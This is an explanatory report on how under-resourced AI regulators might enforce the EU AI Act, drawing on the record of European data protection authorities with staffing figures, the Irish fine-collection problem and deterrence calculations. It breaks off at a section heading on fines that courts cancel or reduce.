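# Enforcement strategies for AI regulators with few resources: the record of data protection authorities

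## Data protection authorities and the new AI regulators

Laws on artificial intelligence are entering the enforcement stage. The European Union's AI Act lets public bodies demand documents from AI companies, test their products, take those products off the market and fine the companies a share of their worldwide turnover. These bodies are small, and several member states have yet to set theirs up. What should an AI regulator with wide powers and few staff do first?

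Data protection authorities (DPAs) have faced the same question for years. A DPA is the independent public body that supervises and enforces personal data law in a country or region. Every EU member state has one, and Germany also has regional ones. Since May 2018 they have enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies and public bodies collect and use information about people. Britain's DPA, the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces a national version of the same law. Together these authorities have tried most of the strategies open to a small regulator, under rules similar enough to allow comparison.

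### What a DPA can do

Article 58 of the European Union's GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), sets out the powers of DPAs. A DPA that suspects a breach can order a company to hand over any information the DPA needs, audit the company's handling of data, and get access to its premises and equipment. It can issue a warning about a planned practice that would probably break the law, or a reprimand for a breach that has already happened. A reprimand is a formal finding that requires no payment, and DPAs often publish it. A corrective order is a binding instruction to change, suspend or stop a practice, and can go as far as permanently banning the use of certain data or halting transfers of data abroad. Fines run up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches, and up to half of that for the rest. DPAs can also give advice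 by publishing opinions and approving industry codes of conduct.

Article 58 does not rank these measures. A DPA may impose a fine in addition to an order or instead of one, "depending on the circumstances of each individual case", and it need not issue a warning first. Two DPAs with the same law and similar staff can therefore have very different enforcement policies.

DPAs have less freedom when a company operates in several countries. Without a rule for allocating cases, such a company could face 27 investigations of a single practice. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the DPA of the country where the company has its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority for cross-border cases. Other DPAs can still receive complaints, but the lead authority investigates and drafts the decision. The others then have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European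 Data Protection Board, on which all the national DPAs sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for most of the largest technology firms. (Amazon's main establishment is in Luxembourg.) One mid-sized national regulator largely decides which of these firms' practices Europe investigates and in what order.

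### The enforcement pyramid and the strategies

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how to choose among such tools. It argues for combining persuasion with sanctions, drawing on game theory and studies of regulators around the world. Its enforcement pyramid arranges responses by severity. At the base, the regulator explains the rule and appeals to the company's sense of responsibility. Companies that ignore this get a warning letter, then a penalty, and at the top the regulator suspends or removes their licence. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement activity that belongs there, so most cases should be resolved at the base.

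Game theory explains why a regulator that deals with the same firm repeatedly starts softly. The firm can comply or evade, and the regulator can help or prosecute. If the firm always evades and the regulator always prosecutes, both spend heavily on lawyers and inspections. If the firm complies and the regulator forgives honest mistakes, both save money. But a firm gains by evading a lenient regulator, and a regulator can score an easy win against a firm that has been open with it. Under "tit for tat", the regulator keeps these temptations in check by cooperating first, punishing the firm when it evades, and cooperating again when the firm does.

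Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, described this style as "contingently tough and forgiving". He thought it worked best for regulators he called Benign Big Guns, who can speak softly because they hold severe sanctions and, just as important, a graded set of milder ones. A regulator with a single enormous penalty is weaker, because nobody believes it will use that penalty on a small breach.

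*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, an article on how the public reacts to regulators, ranks the model in *Responsive Regulation* as arguably the most influential in recent work on enforcement. The model rests on two assumptions that a small regulator may not meet. The firm must expect another encounter, and the regulator must have enough staff to escalate when the firm ignores it. An authority that looks at a given company once in ten years has no second encounter in which to retaliate. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, asked what theories of this kind offer to regulators with such practical problems. One of their cases was a government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections.

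A regulator that cannot take every firm up the pyramid has to decide where its hours go. Four strategies make up most of the debate:

- Exemplary fines are large fines on single firms, meant to change the behaviour of others as well. The effect on the firm that pays is specific deterrence, and the effect on firms that only hear of the case is general deterrence. The same hours could go into many small fines on ordinary firms, which is the main rival to this approach.
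- Concentrating on dominant firms means that the regulator spends most of its effort on the few companies that reach the most people, whatever tool it then uses on them.
- In negotiated compliance the regulator accepts a firm's formal promise to fix a problem, known as an undertaking, in place of further proceedings. Settlements and audits by consent belong here too.
- Under guidance first, the regulator explains the rules, answers questions and gives firms time to adjust before it punishes anyone.

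Data protection authorities (DPAs) have also used sweeps and stop orders. In a sweep, an authority checks many firms against the same short list of requirements and usually sends letters to those that fail. A stop order, the strongest form of corrective order, suspends or ends the use of a system, sometimes within days of the first complaint.

Each strategy's outputs, such as cases and fines, are easy to count. DPAs have much less often measured its outcomes, such as how many firms comply or how many people are better protected.

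### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets different rules for different kinds of AI. It bans some practices, such as using AI to manipulate people harmfully, and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Chatbots must tell users that they are machines, and deepfakes must carry a label. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which are large models that companies build into many products.

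Three enforcers share the work of applying the EU's AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check systems already on the market, oversee most AI systems. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that they can monitor systems remotely, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone may complain to them. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before sale. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the DPA for the EU's own institutions, supervises the AI those institutions use.

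The third enforcer is the European Commission's AI Office, which alone supervises general-purpose models. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the office's supervision to two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company or corporate group developed. The second is systems that are, or are part of, the very large platforms and search engines designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. National authorities still supervise systems in the first group in several areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts.

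Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing, contrasts the GDPR, under which enforcement is decentralised and national DPAs must cooperate through the one-stop shop, with the AI Act, which combines national and central supervision. A large AI developer that sells products built on its own model will mostly deal with the Commission, wherever it has its European headquarters. The risk of a bottleneck has therefore moved from the Irish DPA to the Commission.

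For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter premises, copy records, seal offices during an inspection and order a company to give it access to a system. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding, then reopen the case if the company breaks them. It must publish these decisions and its findings of non-compliance. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company submit to an investigation or obey an order. Under the Omnibus, the Office may reclaim its full costs, including staff, from an operator that broke the rules, while the fines go into the general EU budget.

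The AI Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices, are up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and misleading answers to a regulator up to €7.5 million or 1%. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers of general-purpose models also face fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and the Commission must take account of any commitments they have made when it sets the amount. The AI Act's top rate is well above the GDPR's 4%, but its rate for most other breaches is below it.

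### What applies now, and what the Omnibus delayed

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The duties on model providers had already applied for a year, but no regulator could punish a breach. The transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes also began on 2 August.

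The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. Legislators said they did this mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and testing were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. Slow progress in setting up regulators therefore helped to postpone the rules that most of those regulators will spend their time on.

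For now, a national authority's AI work consists mainly of enforcing the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use.

### How many people, and in how many countries

The AI Office's safety unit, which checks the most advanced models, probably has only 36 to 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 a few days before its powers began. On 31 July McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported for the Associated Press that the Office was gaining 38 more people to monitor companies. By late September the New York Times counted about 40 in the unit, according to Uuk (2026)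 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These reports probably describe largely the same people, because the unit would have passed 70 by then if all 38 had joined the original 36. The estimate excludes the rest of the Office.

Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site. The Omnibus obliges the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but the clause gives no figure and is subject to the normal budget procedure.

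EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act, found on 17 June 2026 that 9 of the 27 had done so: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and 6 had appointed neither.

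Later evidence does not cleanly update the June figure. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published on 1 September, mapped 72 bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. It counts bodies, and some of the countries it covers, such as Austria and Belgium, had made no formal appointment by June. The June figure may also overstate the progress of the countries it includes. It counted Denmark as finished, but in August *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported that Denmark had no supervisor for the new transparency rules, because the bill to create one lapsed when the country held an election in March. Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, said that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

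### DPAs as AI supervisors

In some countries the DPA is also an AI regulator. Denmark and Malta have named their DPAs as market surveillance authorities alongside other agencies. A Dutch draft law would have the DPA and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure coordinate supervision together. Luxembourg's draft law would make its DPA the main authority, and Slovakia's would give its DPA part of the work. Telecoms regulators are a more common choice. Cullen International (2026), a firm that monitors regulation, surveyed 19 countries in April and found that nine had chosen them.

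The case for DPAs rests partly on experience. Mazur, in *What should be the role of DPAs*, argues that they are well suited to overseeing high-risk AI, because most of them have already handled cases about automated decisions. AI developers also often train their systems on personal data, so the two laws will frequently apply to the same product. The legal powers are close as well, as a comparison of the GDPR with the AI Office's powers over AI systems makes plain:

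| Power | DPA under the GDPR | AI Office under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Any information the DPA needs for its tasks | Requests and binding decisions, access to the system itself |
| Inspection | Audits, access to premises and equipment | Remote and on-site inspections, sealing of premises |
| Promises from firms | No express power in Article 58, though national law may add one | Commitments that the Office can make binding |
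| Stopping a practice | Temporary or permanent ban on processing | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a system |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Daily penalties | Only where national law provides them | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The AI Office most resembles the Irish DPA, since both have few staff and regulate some of the richest companies in the world. A national market surveillance authority has more in common with the DPAs of other countries, which deal mostly with local firms and public bodies. Neither comparison is exact, because testing what an AI system does takes skills that checking a privacy notice does not.

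## How budget, staff and caseload limit enforcement

A DPA does not choose most of its work. The GDPR requires it to handle every complaint a person lodges and to investigate each one "to the extent appropriate". It must divide the remaining time among its other duties, which include advising parliament, helping other DPAs and investigating companies on its own initiative.

### Complaints come first

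Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It concluded 11,734 cases, an increase of only 12%, so it received about 4,400 more cases than it concluded. These totals include requests for advice. Only 3,385 of the new cases went on to formal complaint handling, and two thirds of the 2,569 complaints that the Commission concluded dated from earlier years. Its staff also finished four large inquiries, dealt with 6,521 notifications of data breaches and 1,015 requests for help from other European regulators, and attended more than 140 meetings of the European Data Protection Board.

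About a quarter of the Irish DPA's 295 staff deal directly with complaints, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). If those roughly 74 people closed all of the year's cases, they averaged about 160 each, or more than three a week.

Many of the complaints have little to do with the risks that the GDPR's drafters had in mind. In Ireland, 42% concern access requests, in which a person asks an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The Data Protection Commission found that most of these arose from another dispute, such as one with an employer, over money or about poor customer service. Chatbots have added to the load because people use them to write longer complaints, and staff then have to work out what each complaint is about. In June 2026 the Commission was on course to receive more than 20,000 complaints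 that year.

For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 staff members from the DPAs of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. A large majority said that a lack of money and staff was a major obstacle to doing everything the GDPR requires. Many DPAs put complaints first and cut back on public information, advice to lawmakers and investigations they start themselves. In two countries the DPA investigated only in the capital because travel cost too much. One DPA asked notaries to inspect premises elsewhere on its behalf, but often had to go there itself afterwards.

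The loss of own-initiative investigations matters most where people cannot see what is happening to them. Someone whose access request goes unanswered knows it and can complain, but someone refused a loan by a hidden scoring system usually does not know that the system was involved. A DPA that investigates only complaints will therefore find many unanswered access requests but few hidden systems.

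FRA did not check what its interviewees said, and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to blame the present one. At two DPAs, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. But outside reviews support the staff's complaints about resources. Lithuania's justice ministry audited the country's DPA in 2021 and concluded that the DPA would need twice as many people to fulfil its mandate. Three studies commissioned by the Dutch justice ministry confirmed that the Dutch DPA had financial difficulties.

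Better organisation can recover some of the lost time. The Danish DPA mapped its internal procedures and removed wasteful steps, and its cases went from taking two to four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. It used some of the time saved for advice and public information. Spain and Portugal accept complaints only through an online form, and Spain uses automated procedures to sort them by severity. Several DPAs group similar complaints and investigate them together.

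### Budgets and technical staff

The Irish government gave its DPA €29.12 million for 2025, two thirds of it for pay. The DPA's staff grew by half, from 196 at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026. The Dutch DPA had almost €37 million in 2023, according to *Data Protection Day* (2025) by noyb, a campaign group led by the lawyer Max Schrems that brings many of the best-known GDPR complaints. Britain's DPA was far larger than either, with 680 staff in 2020.

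The budgets that the European Data Protection Board has published for its members allow only rough comparisons. EFDPO's *EDPB publishes Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) cautions that national DPAs differ in their duties and in the costs they have to cover. The Irish DPA gave a better sense of scale when it asked for more money and compared itself with the European Commission. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reported that the Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. The Irish DPA then had 280 people for all its work.

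Technical specialists are scarcer than lawyers. In 2020 the browser company Brave found that only five of 28 European DPAs had more than ten specialists examining the technology industry, according to ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse*. Britain's DPA had about 20 such specialists, or 3% of its staff. Brave also claimed that DPAs hesitated to use their powers because they could not afford to defend their decisions in court.

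Hiring has also been difficult since then. Interviewees in almost ten countries told FRA their DPAs had too few IT experts, and one DPA had only two. Many DPAs must recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. Staff at eight or more DPAs said IT specialists left for better-paid private-sector jobs once the DPA had trained them.

A data protection authority (DPA) needs six full-time experts to open and pursue complex technical cases, according to former DPA employees interviewed for Sivan-Sevilla's *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, a survey of 18 DPAs from about 2021. With fewer, they said, it can only react to what comes in. Thirteen of the 18 DPAs had fewer than six. The study used this threshold to sort DPAs into groups, but it is the interviewees' judgement and nobody has tested it against results.

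### Does more money lead to more enforcement?

On average, 1.3% of data protection authorities' cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to noyb's analysis of European Data Protection Board statistics. This counts both complaints and investigations that the authorities opened themselves. The rate ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, and was 0.26% in Ireland.

The low average does not by itself show that DPAs are lax, since many complaints are trivial, unfounded or easily settled. noyb compares the 378 fines that Spain's DPA issued in 2022, on 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets in most of Spain that year, even though a complaint, unlike a speed camera record, only alleges a breach. noyb has stronger evidence from the Netherlands, where the DPA's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in the number of fines. It concludes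 that DPAs lack the will to act more than they lack the means.

Sivan-Sevilla tested both explanations by comparing what DPAs said they would do with what they did. The study scored each DPA's declared strategy on two scales from 0 to 4, with one point for each answer on the stricter side and half a point for "sometimes":

- Breadth of supervision depended on whether the DPA accepts complaints from anyone or only from those affected, whether it deals with every complaint, whether it opens investigations on its own initiative, and whether it widens an investigation beyond the original complaint.
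- Level of coercion depended on whether the DPA fines without giving a second chance, whether it fines without a prior warning, whether it declined to go easy on firms when the GDPR was new, and whether it names the firms concerned.

About half of the 18 DPAs had medium or high scores on both scales. For 15 of the 18, Sivan-Sevilla also had 2019 and 2020 figures for investigations as a share of complaints and for fines as a share of all enforcement outputs, which also include warnings, reprimands and orders.

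The authorities' actions often did not match their strategies. Nine of the 15 investigated about a third of their complaints or fewer, and at 11 of them, fines made up less than half of enforcement outputs. Romania scored 3 out of 4 on both scales, but its investigations equalled 8% of complaints and fines made up 9% of its outputs.

The table shows some of these figures alongside noyb's. In the 2019–2020 columns, the French investigation rate and all Dutch figures cover only 2019, and all Polish figures cover only 2020.

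| DPA | Technical experts | Said it had enough resources | Investigations as a share of complaints, 2019–2020 | Fines as a share of enforcement outputs, 2019–2020 | Average fine, 2019–2020 | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 25 | Yes | 50% | 16% | €10.5 million | 0.10% |
| Poland | 11 | Yes | 29% | 4% | €42,228 | 0.18% |
| Bulgaria | 7 | No | 74% | 77% | €23,607 | 4.19% |
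| Netherlands | 4 | No | 0.2% | 24% | €982,500 | 0.03% |
| Sweden | 3 | Yes | 0.9% | 54% | €649,075 | 0.25% |
| Slovakia | 2 | No | 61% | 47% | €3,468 | 6.84% |

To explain the gaps, Sivan-Sevilla used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that regularly accompany a result. The conditions were the number of technical experts, whether the DPA considered its resources sufficient, whether its budget depended on fines, and how much the national press wrote about data protection. The DPAs of France, Poland and the United Kingdom had many experts, considered their resources sufficient and chose broad supervision. Those of Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia also chose broad supervision, although they had few experts and said they lacked resources. Of these five, only Slovakia's then acted on its strategy.

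This only weakly supports the view that scarcity stops DPAs from doing what they intend. The method can find patterns but cannot establish causes. The analysis also found no combination of factors that explained why some DPAs declare a harsher policy on sanctions than others. The answers were self-reported, and fewer than half of the DPAs contacted took part. Estonia and Iceland reported sufficient resources with one technical expert each, so respondents clearly had different ideas of "enough". The Czech DPA also fits the pattern badly, because it had the softest declared policy on sanctions (a score of zero), yet 83% of its enforcement outputs were fines. However, its total and average amounts imply only 19 fines in two years, so a few cases either way would change that percentage a great deal.

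Caseload alone does not explain the differences either. The Dutch DPA had roughly one employee for every 140 complaints and the Belgian DPA had one for every five, but across all the DPAs Sivan-Sevilla found only a weak correlation (0.17) between staff per complaint and the tendency to investigate. This suggests that a larger budget helps a DPA carry out its enforcement strategy only if the extra staff time goes to enforcement. At a DPA with a growing backlog, all of that time may go to handling complaints.

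### Who pays the regulator

The state funds most DPAs, so a minister can hold down a DPA's budget because the DPA is inconvenient or because other spending, such as hospitals, seems more important. Some of the ministries that set these budgets also run large databases that the DPA is supposed to supervise, and a few interviewees told FRA that this can look like a conflict of interest when the DPA does not investigate those ministries. In two member states the annual budget arrived about two years late. Ireland's DPA asked for €39.8 million for 2026, more than a third above its 2025 budget, but the government granted an increase of about 10%, The Irish Times reported. The public expenditure department had earlier told it to stop hiring for four to six weeks. The Irish state keeps the fines that the courts confirm, so they do not add to the DPA's budget.

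Britain's DPA collects a fee from organisations that handle personal data. Fees give a regulator an income that does not depend on yearly budget negotiations between ministries, without giving it a financial incentive to issue fines. But the income depends on how many organisations pay, and that number can stay flat while complaints rise sharply. The regulator also has to find and pursue those that do not pay.

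Sivan-Sevilla counted three DPAs whose budgets depend partly on fines, in Bulgaria, Slovakia and the German city-state of Hamburg. Bulgaria declared a soft strategy, scoring 1 out of 4 for supervision and 1.5 for coercion, but its investigations equalled 74% of complaints and 77% of its enforcement outputs were fines. The study formally finds that DPAs with such budgets enforce more than their declared strategies suggest, but this finding is based on Bulgaria alone. The pattern may be wider, because these three DPAs were the only ones in the study that both investigated and fined at high rates, and Hamburg had also declared a soft policy on sanctions.

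Three authorities are too few to prove that income from fines caused the fining. If it did, a DPA that needs fines to pay salaries would prefer quick cases against firms that pay without a fight, and avoid long ones against companies that can afford years of appeals. Its income would also fall as firms began to comply. The AI Office has a different incentive because it can reclaim its costs but does not keep the fines.

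### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Its figures are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic, and they do not describe any real authority.

A hypothetical DPA has ten investigators. After holidays, illness and training, each works 200 days a year, for a total of 2,000 person-days. Complaints take up 1,200 of these, leaving 800 for cases the DPA chooses itself. A contested case against a large company takes 500 person-days, including the technical analysis, the hearing, the written decision and its defence in court. A small fine on a local firm takes 25. A warning letter takes one, which covers a short check against a list and sending a standard text. A real contested case would run over several years, but would take the same number of person-days in total.

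| How the DPA spends its 800 days | Contested cases | Small fines | Warning letters | Firms reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large case, the rest on small fines | 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Small fines only | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Letters only | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| A mixture | 1 | 6 | 150 | 157 |

Letters take much less staff time than fines, but some firms ignore them. Suppose one firm in ten does, and the DPA fines each of those firms, as the enforcement pyramid requires. Each letter then takes an average of 3.5 days, made up of one day for the letter and a tenth of the 25 days that a fine takes. The 800 days are enough for about 228 letters and 23 fines. A DPA that sends 800 letters has no time to follow up on any of them, and firms may soon notice the lack of follow-up.

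A large case can use up all the time that a small DPA's team has for the year if the company appeals and the case takes 800 days instead of 500. The DPA may then complete nothing else for several years, while a DPA with 200 investigators could absorb the overrun.

The time spent on complaints matters most in the example. If complaints rise by 45%, as Ireland's cases did in 2025, and each takes as long as before, they use 1,740 days and leave 260, too few for the DPA to take on a contested case. Its freely available time falls by two thirds with no change in staff. If the DPA instead handles its original load of complaints 20% faster, it gains 240 days, which is 30% more time for its own cases. For a small authority, faster complaint handling may be the cheapest way to increase enforcement.

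### Why outputs are poor evidence of outcomes

The last column of the worked example counts firms reached, and annual reports contain many similar totals. These totals can be a poor guide to outcomes, because one large case that changes a service used by millions of people might matter more than 800 letters that each change a shop's privacy notice.

Outputs can mislead even as measures of effort. Slovakia leads Europe in the share of cases that end in a fine and France is near the bottom, but the average French fine in 2019 and 2020 was about 3,000 times the average Slovak one. Definitions also differ. In Sivan-Sevilla's data, Slovenia's DPA investigated more than 100% of its complaints, because the count includes investigations that did not start with a complaint.

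Trends can be just as hard to interpret. Data breach notifications to the Irish DPA fell by 16% in 2025, which could mean that companies had fewer breaches or that they reported fewer of them. A Danish official told FRA that an organisation that reports many breaches may simply know the rules well, and that it might be more interesting to inspect the ones that never report any. A rise in fines can likewise come from a stricter regulator, worse behaviour by companies or a batch of easy cases.

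*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews empirical work on European data protection law since the law's beginnings. It describes a "modest body" of evidence that is widely scattered and that lawyers and regulators make little use of. The revised version, *Mapping the Empirical Literature of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (2025), still describes a "striking disconnect" between legal debate and empirical findings.

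The GDPR's effects are hard to measure, partly because it took effect across the EU on one day and many companies elsewhere changed their practices at the same time. Researchers therefore have no unaffected group of firms for comparison. They can see from outside whether a website sets tracking cookies without consent, but not whether a company deletes its old customer files, so much of the evidence concerns what is visible on a web page.

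A regulator could learn more about its effect by checking a random sample of firms before it acts and again a year later, and doing the same for a second group that it leaves alone. At one day per check, checking two groups of 50 firms twice would take 200 of the example team's 800 days.

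## Fines: a few large ones or many small ones

How strongly a fine deters firms depends on its size, how likely it is, whether it would survive in court and how soon they would have to pay.

### The deterrence calculation

The standard economic account of deterrence combines these factors in one formula:

Expected fine in today's money = p × s × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

- F is the size of the fine.
- p is the chance that the regulator discovers the breach and fines the firm for it.
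- s is the chance that the fine survives an appeal.
- t is the number of years between the breach and the payment.
- r is the yearly return that the firm could earn on the money in the meantime.

A firm that cares only about money will break the rule whenever it gains more from doing so than the expected fine.

The two cases below use hypothetical firms and assumed figures. In the first, a global platform faces a large fine. Regulators and campaigners watch it closely, so it has a 50% chance of being fined, and it fights the decision for years. In the second, a local firm faces a small fine. One in five breaches by such firms leads to a complaint, and 2.5% of complaints lead to a fine, the rate in Spain in 2022, so the local firm's chance of a fine is 0.5%. Both firms could earn 8% a year on their money.

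| Step | Large contested fine | Small quick fine |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fine | €100 million | €40,000 |
| After the chance of being fined | 50%: €50 million | 0.5%: €200 |
| After the chance of surviving appeal | 60%: €30 million | 95%: €190 |
| After the delay | 10 years: €13.9 million | 1 year: €176 |

Appeals and delay remove most of the large fine's deterrent effect. The platform also earns money from the breach every year but pays the fine only at the end. Over ten years, a practice that earns the platform more than about €2.1 million a year is worth more than the expected fine.

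The small fine has an expected cost of only €176, almost entirely because it is so unlikely. Few firms would change how they work to avoid that, and a fine ten times as large would raise it only to €1,759. If the regulator checked enough firms to raise the chance of a fine from 0.5% to 10%, the same €40,000 fine would have an expected cost of €3,519. For the platform, cutting the delay from ten years to three would raise the expected cost to €23.8 million, and also raising the chance of the fine surviving appeal to 90% would bring it to €35.7 million.

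The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity, corrective orders and compensation claims from the people affected. It also assumes that managers know their true chance of being fined. The best argument for issuing many small fines and publishing them is that a shop owner who hears that a neighbour has been fined may think the chance is far higher than 0.5%. With the staff times assumed in the earlier example, one contested case takes as long as 20 small fines.

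### Ireland: €4 billion imposed, €20 million collected

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a table that the Irish DPA last updated on 20 April 2026, lists 35 fines since 2020 with a total of €4,038,254,500. The DPA has collected about €20 million of this, or 0.5%. Sorting the fines by size shows which ones firms pay:

| Size of fine | Number | Total imposed | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than €17 million | 10 | €4,012 million | Nothing: all ten are under appeal |
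| €1 million to €17 million | 2 | €22.5 million | €17 million, from one fine |
| Less than €1 million | 23 | €3.75 million | €3.08 million, from 20 fines |

The largest fine that Ireland has collected is the €17 million it imposed on Meta in March 2022. Of the 13 fines on large technology companies, the only other one it has collected is €450,000 from Twitter. Of the 21 fines that it has collected in all, 11 fell on public bodies such as councils, universities and the child and family agency, so the money went from one public account to another. (Britain's DPA largely avoids fining public bodies.)

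The cause is a rule in Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 that a fine does not become payable until a court confirms it. If the firm does not appeal, the DPA must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the firm has 28 days to pay after receiving a payment notice. If the firm appeals, the DPA cannot collect anything until the appeal is over. Confirming even a small fine can take a long time. The DPA fined Sligo County Council €29,500 in November 2024, and 17 months later the table still listed the fine as "Not Confirmed".

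An appeal therefore postpones payment by years, and the firm can use the money in the meantime. This gives it a reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. But whether a firm appeals does not depend only on the size of the fine. Meta paid the €17 million fine, while its subsidiary WhatsApp is still contesting one of €5.5 million. Firms probably also appeal when a decision threatens how they run a service.

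The total has grown since April. On 21 September the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data. By then it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Google went to court in November to challenge its fine, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). A week later, The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) reported that the dating app was contesting a fine it had received in October.

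### Where the years go

Much of the delay comes before the regulator issues a fine. The Irish DPA opened the Google inquiry in February 2020 and took more than six and a half years to decide it. The breaches it found took place between May 2018 and February 2020. If Google's appeal lasts as long as WhatsApp's already has, it will not pay before 2031.

A firm can also go to court before the regulator makes a final decision. In 2018 one person complained about how Meta handled their data. The DPA sent Meta a draft decision in October 2025, with a proposed fine of €360 million to €430 million, and Meta challenged the draft. Meta lost on every ground in May 2026, almost eight years after the complaint, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026).

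One appeal can also delay others. WhatsApp has contested its €225 million fine since 2021. The Irish DPA had raised the fine because the European Data Protection Board intervened, and WhatsApp wanted to challenge the Board's decision directly in the EU courts. A lower EU court refused to allow this, but the EU's top court ruled for WhatsApp in February 2026 (Business Recorder, *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*, 2026). The Irish DPA had said that many of its other fines depended on this case (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). Newman (2026) reported in *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* that Meta's challenge to its €1.2 billion fine could now go ahead too.

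LinkedIn's appeal shows how many preliminary questions can come before the main one. The DPA fined the company €310 million in October 2024. In 2026 the High Court held that judges have discretion to consider evidence the DPA never saw (Irish Legal News, *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*). Two years after the fine, the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on the preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). If courts often admit new evidence, a DPA will have to prepare parts of its case twice.

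TikTok's case moved faster. In 2025 the Irish DPA fined it €530 million and ordered it to suspend transfers of European users' data to China unless it complied with the law within six months. The High Court put the payment and the suspension on hold during the appeal, and the Supreme Court unanimously refused to lift the hold, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok*. Halpin's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* reports that in June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but told the DPA to reconsider the corrective measures. About a year after its decision, the DPA had won on the law but had not collected the fine, and no suspension was in force.

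Defending decisions on appeal takes up staff time that lawyers could spend preparing new ones. Meta alone had nine appeals pending against the Irish DPA in October 2025, according to the High Court judge Cahill in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v Data Protection Commissioner* (2025).

Delays also occur outside Ireland. In July 2026 the EU's top court dismissed Google's appeal against a €4.1 billion competition fine, eight years after the European Commission imposed it, as The Irish Times reported in *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission won, but it has many more staff than any DPA and has enforced competition law for decades.

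### Fines that courts cancel or reduce

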